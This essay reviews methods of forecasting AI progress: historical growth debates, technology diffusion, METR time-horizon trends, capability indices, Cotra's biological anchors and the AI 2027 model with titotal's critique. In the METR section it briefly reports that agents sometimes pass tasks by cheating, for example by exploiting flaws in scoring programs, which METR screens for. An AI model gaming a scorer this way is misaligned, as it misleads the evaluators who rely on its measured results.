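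The older trend in Kremer's table depends heavily on the world population in AD 1, which nobody knows to within a factor of 1.5. The table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from about 0.037 percent before AD 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the AD 1 population was 1.5 times larger, at 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042 percent to 0.034 percent.

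Paul Christiano accepted much of this in his reply to Garfinkel, but thought it mostly removed one piece of evidence without affecting the others. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and a model with three separate exponentials fits that period badly despite having more parameters. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, although a growth rate that rises with any positive power of size leads to an explosion. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all those episodes are in the past.

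I̶t seems to me that Garfinkel is right about the data

Without the ancient figures, a forecaster can't tell whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps, but in both cases it sped up greatly at least once. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* raises the question of whether another new mode of growth could emerge if one has emerged before. Forecasters can therefore use history to rebut the claim that growth must stay at 2 or 3 percent a year, but not to predict when it might speed up again.

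### Looking for early signs

Another approach is to ask what the economy would look like shortly before a growth explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a model in which growth depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, mainly labour. If computing replaces them easily enough, it takes a growing share of the economy and growth keeps rising. If it doesn't, scarce labour holds growth back however cheap computers become. In one simulation with easy replacement and computing that improved by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years.

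Nordhaus concluded from his tests that a growth explosion was not near. If it were, productivity growth should have been rising and the total stock of capital should have been growing faster than output. According to a forum summary of the tests, productivity growth was instead slowing, and capital was slowly shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, as expected before an explosion, but at those rates it was still about a century away.

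His paper appeared in a journal in 2021, but the tests use data that end around 2015, before the current AI systems. The model also assumes that how easily computing replaces labour stays constant, and AI that could do most jobs would change that. Productivity figures might look nearly the same five years before such AI as fifty years before it, so the tests are evidence against a slow build-up that is already under way but provide little evidence about a sharp change later.

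### Arguments about explosive growth from AI

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed the case for AI-driven explosive growth against nine objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). The case rests on the feedback described above, on how quickly the number of AI workers could grow, and on the one-off gain from automating many tasks in a short time. The objections include regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. Erdil and Besiroglu judged most objections unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

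The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that such forecasts depend on exactly how much output rises with capital. Once AI replaces labour, output depends only on capital, which includes the AI workers. If 1 percent more capital yields exactly 1 percent more output, growth continues at a constant rate. If it yields slightly more, growth accelerates without limit, and if it yields slightly less, growth eventually slows.

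The criticism is a good argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against a long burst of fast growth. If 1 percent more capital yields only 0.9 percent more output, and growth starts at 30 percent a year, growth is still about 24 percent a year by the time capital has grown tenfold.

Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. If AI did nine tenths of the work of making something instantly and for free, but people still had to do the last tenth at their old speed, output per worker could rise at most tenfold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve limit the whole economy, along with one in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that a bottleneck in one industry can hold back others that depend on its inventions. Growth could still be fast before it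 reached a limit like the tenfold one. A tenfold rise over nine years would be about 29 percent a year, so forecasters need to know how quickly the other nine tenths becomes automated.

### How slowly inventions spread

Factory electrification is the best-known example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. As the economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half.

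The delay came mostly from the design of existing factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts, and owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners build on a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still made money.

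In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

The 45-year lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country. Adding it to the date of the first chatbot would be a mistake, because anyone with an internet connection could use the leading chatbots soon after their release. The delay that matters for AI is the one between getting a technology and making good use of it, which was long for electricity in American factories.

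### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case that the speed of adoption will determine how quickly AI has its effects. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect large effects over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that the last two can happen only as fast as people, firms and institutions change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine.

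Adoption surveys can measure how many people have tried a tool or how much they rely on it. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are too old to describe AI use today, but any newer survey that counts only users will still not show how much they rely on AI.

The AI Futures Project disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that people had already taken up AI unusually quickly, often without waiting for their employers, and that very capable AI would not need to spread through the economy before it became dangerous or sped up research. The first point shows that access is no longer much of a barrier, though an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot may resemble the factory owner who replaced the engine without reorganising the factory. The second point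 is stronger, because firms had to do the reorganising themselves when they adopted electric motors, while sufficiently capable AI might do much of it for them. Whether it could depends on future AI capabilities, so the history of earlier inventions can't settle the question.

Surveys of firms can track adoption as it happens, but the results depend on how the questions are worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and in November 2025 it changed to a broader question about use in any business function. A firm that used AI only for marketing might answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series into a single trend would therefore overstate how fast adoption grew.

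### Which forecasts the two histories inform

Past accelerations in growth are evidence about whether very fast growth is possible at all, and past adoption of inventions about how quickly AI will be deployed, so the two histories conflict less than they first appear to. The adoption record gives a good reason to doubt any forecast in which most firms reorganise within a year or two of a new AI capability. A forecaster could consistently expect a slow start while firms adapt, then explosive growth.

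Rates of economic growth and of the spread of inventions provide little direct evidence about the pace of AI research. A few companies do most of the leading work, and they can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. Their research could become several times faster before the change was visible in world output or in a survey of ordinary firms. Slow adoption elsewhere today is about as consistent with an automated coder arriving in 2028 as with one arriving in 2045.

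Adoption affects research indirectly, through funding. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from sales and partly with money from investors who expect future sales. If customers take decades to find profitable uses for AI, the companies may be unable to keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Forecasts that assume this growth will continue would then give dates that are too early.

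## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Tests of AI systems are more direct evidence about the pace of AI research than economic history is. The simplest way to forecast from them is to plot the results against time and extend the line, which requires a scale that fits both old and new systems. Most benchmarks (standard sets of problems for testing AI) don't provide one, because models go from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them within a few years, and scores on one benchmark aren't comparable with scores on its successor.

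*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes the time horizon, measured by how long tasks take skilled humans, as a scale that stays useful for longer.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

The researchers, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. An eight-hour task involves making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest takes about 30 hours. A program scores every task.

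METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, although the researchers had to use their own estimates for 21 tasks.

They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve to this decline:

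chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-minute one, so its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes. If h is still two hours but β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only 12 minutes.

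A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

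Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and the fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the line's slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon and move the line up without changing its slope much.

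### Two revisions in 2026

In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks made recent progress look faster.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
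| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their old values. Among the retested models, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. These changes lowered the early points and raised the late ones, which made the line steeper. The models had not changed, so the drop from 165 to 131 days came mostly from the choice of tasks. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

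In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in fitting the logistic curves. The procedure had penalised steep curves, and the resulting shallow ones overstated the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models by up to about a fifth. After the correction, the trend was almost unchanged, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at just under 12 hours. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

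### From twelve hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month. A new employee often starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does.

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which gives these dates:

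| Doubling time | Time needed | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days | About two years | February 2028 |

Changing only the fitting window moves the date by more than a year. The 2025 paper's central estimate was the middle of 2029, with an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even the slowest line in the table now gives a date before that interval, because later models rose above the original trend. The interval covered only measurement noise, and Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work.

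A mistake in the current horizon matters less than a mistake in the slope. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of twelve, reaching a one-month horizon would take one more doubling, which would delay it by three months on the fastest trend line and six and a half months on the slowest.

There are reasonable arguments for more than one window. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it took up a large share. The post therefore expected the doubling time to return to seven months during 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who accepts this argument should start from today's level and extrapolate at the older, slower rate.

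Doubling-time estimates for a single year are too unstable to be conclusive. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the two years combined, using different tasks and a few more models.

Greenblatt also used the measurements to test his hypothesis that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. That result was much more likely if progress was only somewhat faster than before than if there had been a sudden leap, so it was evidence against a leap.

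In November 2026, METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks than before, along with more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time does not show the slowdown the forum post expected, although a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show one.

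The time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. That is close to the 131-day trend and a modest success for extrapolation. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks changed and the 40 hours comes from a round figure of "about a week". A working month is two doublings above 40 hours. The horizon would reach it in April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in October 2027 if it doubled every 196 days.

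### The shape of the curve

METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The trend could still follow an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data don't show where the levelling would begin.

Small departures from an exponential trend barely change the forecast date for a near target but greatly change it for a distant one. The table starts from 12 hours and assumes the next doubling takes 131 days.

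| Each later doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 14 months | 23 months |
| The same time | 16 months | 32 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 19 months | 44 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.6 years. An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinite economic output, because it means only that an AI can complete tasks that people can, whatever their length. Either a steadily accelerating trend or a single speed-up in 2024 would produce the shorter doubling times in recent windows. Researchers who use the time horizon as an input to models of research automation have to choose between these shapes, and the measurements only weakly constrain that choice.

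### How reliable the AI has to be

An employer who can't easily check an AI's work needs it to succeed much more than half the time. In the 2025 paper, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, but was four to six times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50 percent figure. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, or 21 months if each takes 89 days and nearly four years if each takes 196.

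The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The real model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. Similar failures may help explain this difference.

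*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task length increases by the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes, and the 99 percent horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

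### Too few long tasks

METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and relied on estimates for the other 26. It found that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to a working year, excludes models with horizons above that limit when fitting its line. This avoids the least reliable measurements but discards the newest evidence about whether the trend has changed.

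A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR removed the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done well on a few machine-learning problems. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its horizon by improving on the few topics that the long tasks cover. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning ones. Correcting for errors in the task lengths reduced the 12-hour estimate to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Either change delays the projected date of a 167-hour horizon by less than one doubling time.

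The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, a given increase in task length doesn't correspond to the same increase in difficulty as elsewhere.

Agents sometimes pass tasks by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, and its staff review suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. Because there are few long tasks, decisions about a few runs can noticeably change a leading model's measured time horizon.

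### Passing a test and doing a job

METR's contractors did each task without knowing the project, like new employees. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes an experienced insider 40 minutes to about two and a half hours.

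The tasks are also unusually tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is some evidence that models reach a given level of performance later on messier tasks but don't improve more slowly on them, at least when the tasks are no messier than these.

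In March 2026, METR tested a different part of the gap by asking maintainers of software projects to judge code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, according to METR's *Notes*. METR concludes that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better prompting. In ordinary work, a programmer can usually revise a rejected change.

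Forecasters cannot account for this finding by shortening the time horizon by a fixed percentage. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, even a model that passed every test would never succeed more than 50 percent of the time, so no model would have a 50 percent horizon for mergeable code. Maintainers probably reject less of the simplest work. To convert the trend for passing tests into a trend for mergeable code, a forecaster would need to know how the rejection rate varies with task length and whether it is falling.

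METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised and said that much more work was needed. Choosing research directions requires this kind of judgement, and nobody yet has a long enough series of results to extrapolate a trend in it.

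### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't need human task times. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, following a logistic curve. Old and new benchmarks can be compared through models tested on both. Analysts then plot the highest capability score so far against time and fit a line.

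*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says Epoch estimates that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The forum post on METR's horizons notes that the ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. That makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the whole speed-up in its horizons.

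Points on the index have no natural meaning, so predicting when AI will reach a milestone requires converting them into another measure. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which closely matches METR's trend since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. Equal steps on the index may also stop corresponding to equal steps in useful ability as models move beyond the range the rule covers.

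Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made such a conversion using Anthropic's internal index. He estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to METR's later measurement of about a working week. However, progress may show up late in public models. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that public models are consistent with a single jump in capability at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included in its study of acceleration at the company, suggest a faster trend.

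### Benchmark trends against work inside AI companies

Naam argues that these trends describe benchmarks and badly overstate what AI does in practice. OpenAI and Google have published how often their own staff's AI agents succeed on research tasks of different lengths. He estimates from these data that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from the ECI, converted to METR's scale, are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

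Part of the gap comes from using different people's times to measure task length. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the programmers whose times METR uses, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. He also compares the company data with horizons predicted from an index, not with METR results for the same models, so errors in converting the index to horizons could account for some of the rest.

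If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay a forecast by about five doublings, which is 15 months if each doubling takes 89 days and 2.7 years if each takes 196 days. The longer delay could move a forecast from next year to the end of the decade without changing the overall picture. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied.

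OpenAI's published figures support a weaker version of this claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the middle of each range gives approximate horizons:

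| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest results, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. These estimates are crude because they use only two data points for each month. The 80 percent figures are also far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to estimate them, though the October figure matches Naam's. The estimates suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable, so the choice of success rate largely determines how large the gap appears and how fast it seems to grow.

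The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore depends on the mix of tasks a company gives its agents.

According to the Russian report, OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks over the year as the models improved. If staff moved on to harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate progress, and some of the growing gap would come from the change in tasks. Redwood Research's estimates for company work are consistent with this, since they showed little sign of a fast-growing gap. OpenAI could largely settle the question by running each new model on a fixed sample of its past research tasks and publishing the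 success rates for short tasks as well as long ones.

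## Models that estimate when AI will automate research and other work

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever produced the trend will continue. But shortages of chips or money could slow the trend, and AI that helps with research could speed it up. Researchers build timelines models to try to account for such effects. They choose inputs, such as how quickly computing power will grow, write equations that connect them, and calculate when AI will cross some threshold. They usually give each input a range, draw a random value from every range, and repeat the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates, which is their forecast.

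### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the most influential early model in 2020. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation the human brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She also projected how much computation developers could afford each year. The forecast date is the first year they could afford to train such a network.

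Nobody knows how much computation such an AI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, including the figures for a human lifetime and for all of evolution that Davidson later used in his trial model. Her median date was around 2050.

An algorithm that halves the computation needed for training helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Forecasters therefore multiply computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute.

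Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. She was nearly right about how fast spending on AI would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. She did not account for companies running their training for longer. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

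A simplified example shows how much this error matters. The largest training run in 2020 used about 10^23 operations. Suppose transformative AI needed 10^35 operations with that year's algorithms, a trillion times more. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as it recently has, closing the gap takes 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 12 years at the actual rate. If computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, it takes 41 years at Cotra's rate and 18 at the actual rate. The error matters more when computing power grows slowly, because algorithmic progress then has to close more of the gap.

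Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on such a narrow problem, so she used a rate equivalent to halving every 32 months. The actual rate was a halving about every eight months, so even the study's unadjusted figure would have been much too slow. According to the retrospective, progress on the image test was slower because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for it, while plenty remained for the hardest AI problems. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

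Later models added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's 2023 model gave a date in the early 2040s. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model with newer data on computing power and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

The retrospective calls Cotra's date implausibly late, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this judgment only compares her forecast with newer ones. The data have tested her growth rates but haven't reduced the uncertainty about how much computation is required. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, isn't a neutral judge, because he also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with much earlier dates. Correcting one input may also exaggerate how close the model came to today's forecasts. If Cotra had entered 200 percent in 2020, the model would have produced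 a date that few people then found believable, and she might have raised the computation requirement in response.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a model to support its dates. The model used METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. It estimated the arrival date of a superhuman coder, which the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

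The simpler of its two versions extends the trend in the 80 percent time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. The central estimate was that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 45 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They gave the remaining 10 percent to growth that slows down.

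They also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, which is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Eli Lifland chose ten years, which is about 16. Counting from April 2025, the central estimates give these dates:

| Growth in the time horizon | Month and a half | Ten years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | January 2029 | May 2031 | Never |
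| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | September 2027 | May 2028 | January 2029 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. The higher threshold delays the forecast date by more than two years under exponential growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth. The date therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on the threshold, although the threshold specifies what the AI can do.

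The model then added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up research. Lifland's central guess was that AI already made software research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The speed-up rose smoothly between those two points in every run, so progress accelerated even in the runs labelled exponential. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

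The second version, which the forecasters preferred, tried to account for the difference between passing tests and doing a job. It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. It then added the time needed to extend AI's time horizon to month-long software tasks with clear instructions and tests, and the time needed to close several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling much larger and more complicated codebases. The central estimates were about 18 months for extending the horizon and about two years for closing the gaps. No data exist on how long the gaps will take to close, so the forecasters estimated each one directly.

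### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The most striking objection concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

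This sum doesn't include the starting horizon, so the forecast barely depends on how good AI is today, which looks badly wrong. If AI could manage only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 extra doublings to reach 15 minutes, but the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months. The date for Lifland's ten-year threshold would move by only eight months.

The model also fitted the past poorly. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. With the model's speed-up included, the superexponential curve did not match METR's measurements of earlier models.

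titotal found differences between the write-up and the code as well. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human score, and the curve gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The code never used the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate. titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list the dates. The project had also publicised a graph of rising time horizons that the model had not produced, with a caption saying each doubling got 15 percent easier instead of 10.

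titotal's last main argument was that the data can't choose between curves. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain points should count more than others. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

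### Replies and corrections

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. One bug in how the code calculated the research speed-up had made the median about nine months too early. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. The project says a change of this size is normal in a young field and argues that 30 percent is still a lot.

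The project defended superexponential growth with two arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. The second is that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learned them for one long task could use them on much longer ones.

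titotal doubted that anything could cause such fast improvement at the far end of the curve. With the model's central inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for much change in the supply of chips, data or researchers. Someone who accepts the second argument could reply that an AI able to sustain a project for 1,000 years has little left to learn for a longer one. That seems plausible for extreme horizons. It does little to establish that doublings get easier between 15 minutes and a week, where the model also applied the 10 percent rule. Lifland himself expects substantial acceleration to begin only at horizons of weeks to months.

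The project has a better answer to the 15-nanosecond example. It argues that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This removes the absurd result, but how quickly doublings get easier is still a guess.

Fixing the bug made the model's account of past research speed-ups much more realistic. It also improved the superexponential curve's fit to past time horizons but worsened the exponential curve's fit. The project admits that it was lucky the superexponential fit improved, since it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. It also agrees with titotal that many curves fit the data.

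In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the inputs should have had wider ranges and that the model broke when started from very short horizons. But he thought titotal was asking a forecast of AI to meet the standards of a physics model. People have to make decisions that depend on when AI will arrive, so they need the best probability available even if the data are poor. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about AI even if they never state it. titotal's advice was to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project agrees but says these plans must also work if AI arrives soon.

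Mowshowitz's reply gives a good reason to have a probability but a weaker one for taking it from a complicated model. Lifland distrusted the model's output enough to put his own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder at 2030, when an updated version of the model gave December 2028. The published corrections later moved the simpler version of the model close to his estimate, so in this case his intuition about likely mistakes improved on the calculation.

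### The AI Futures Model

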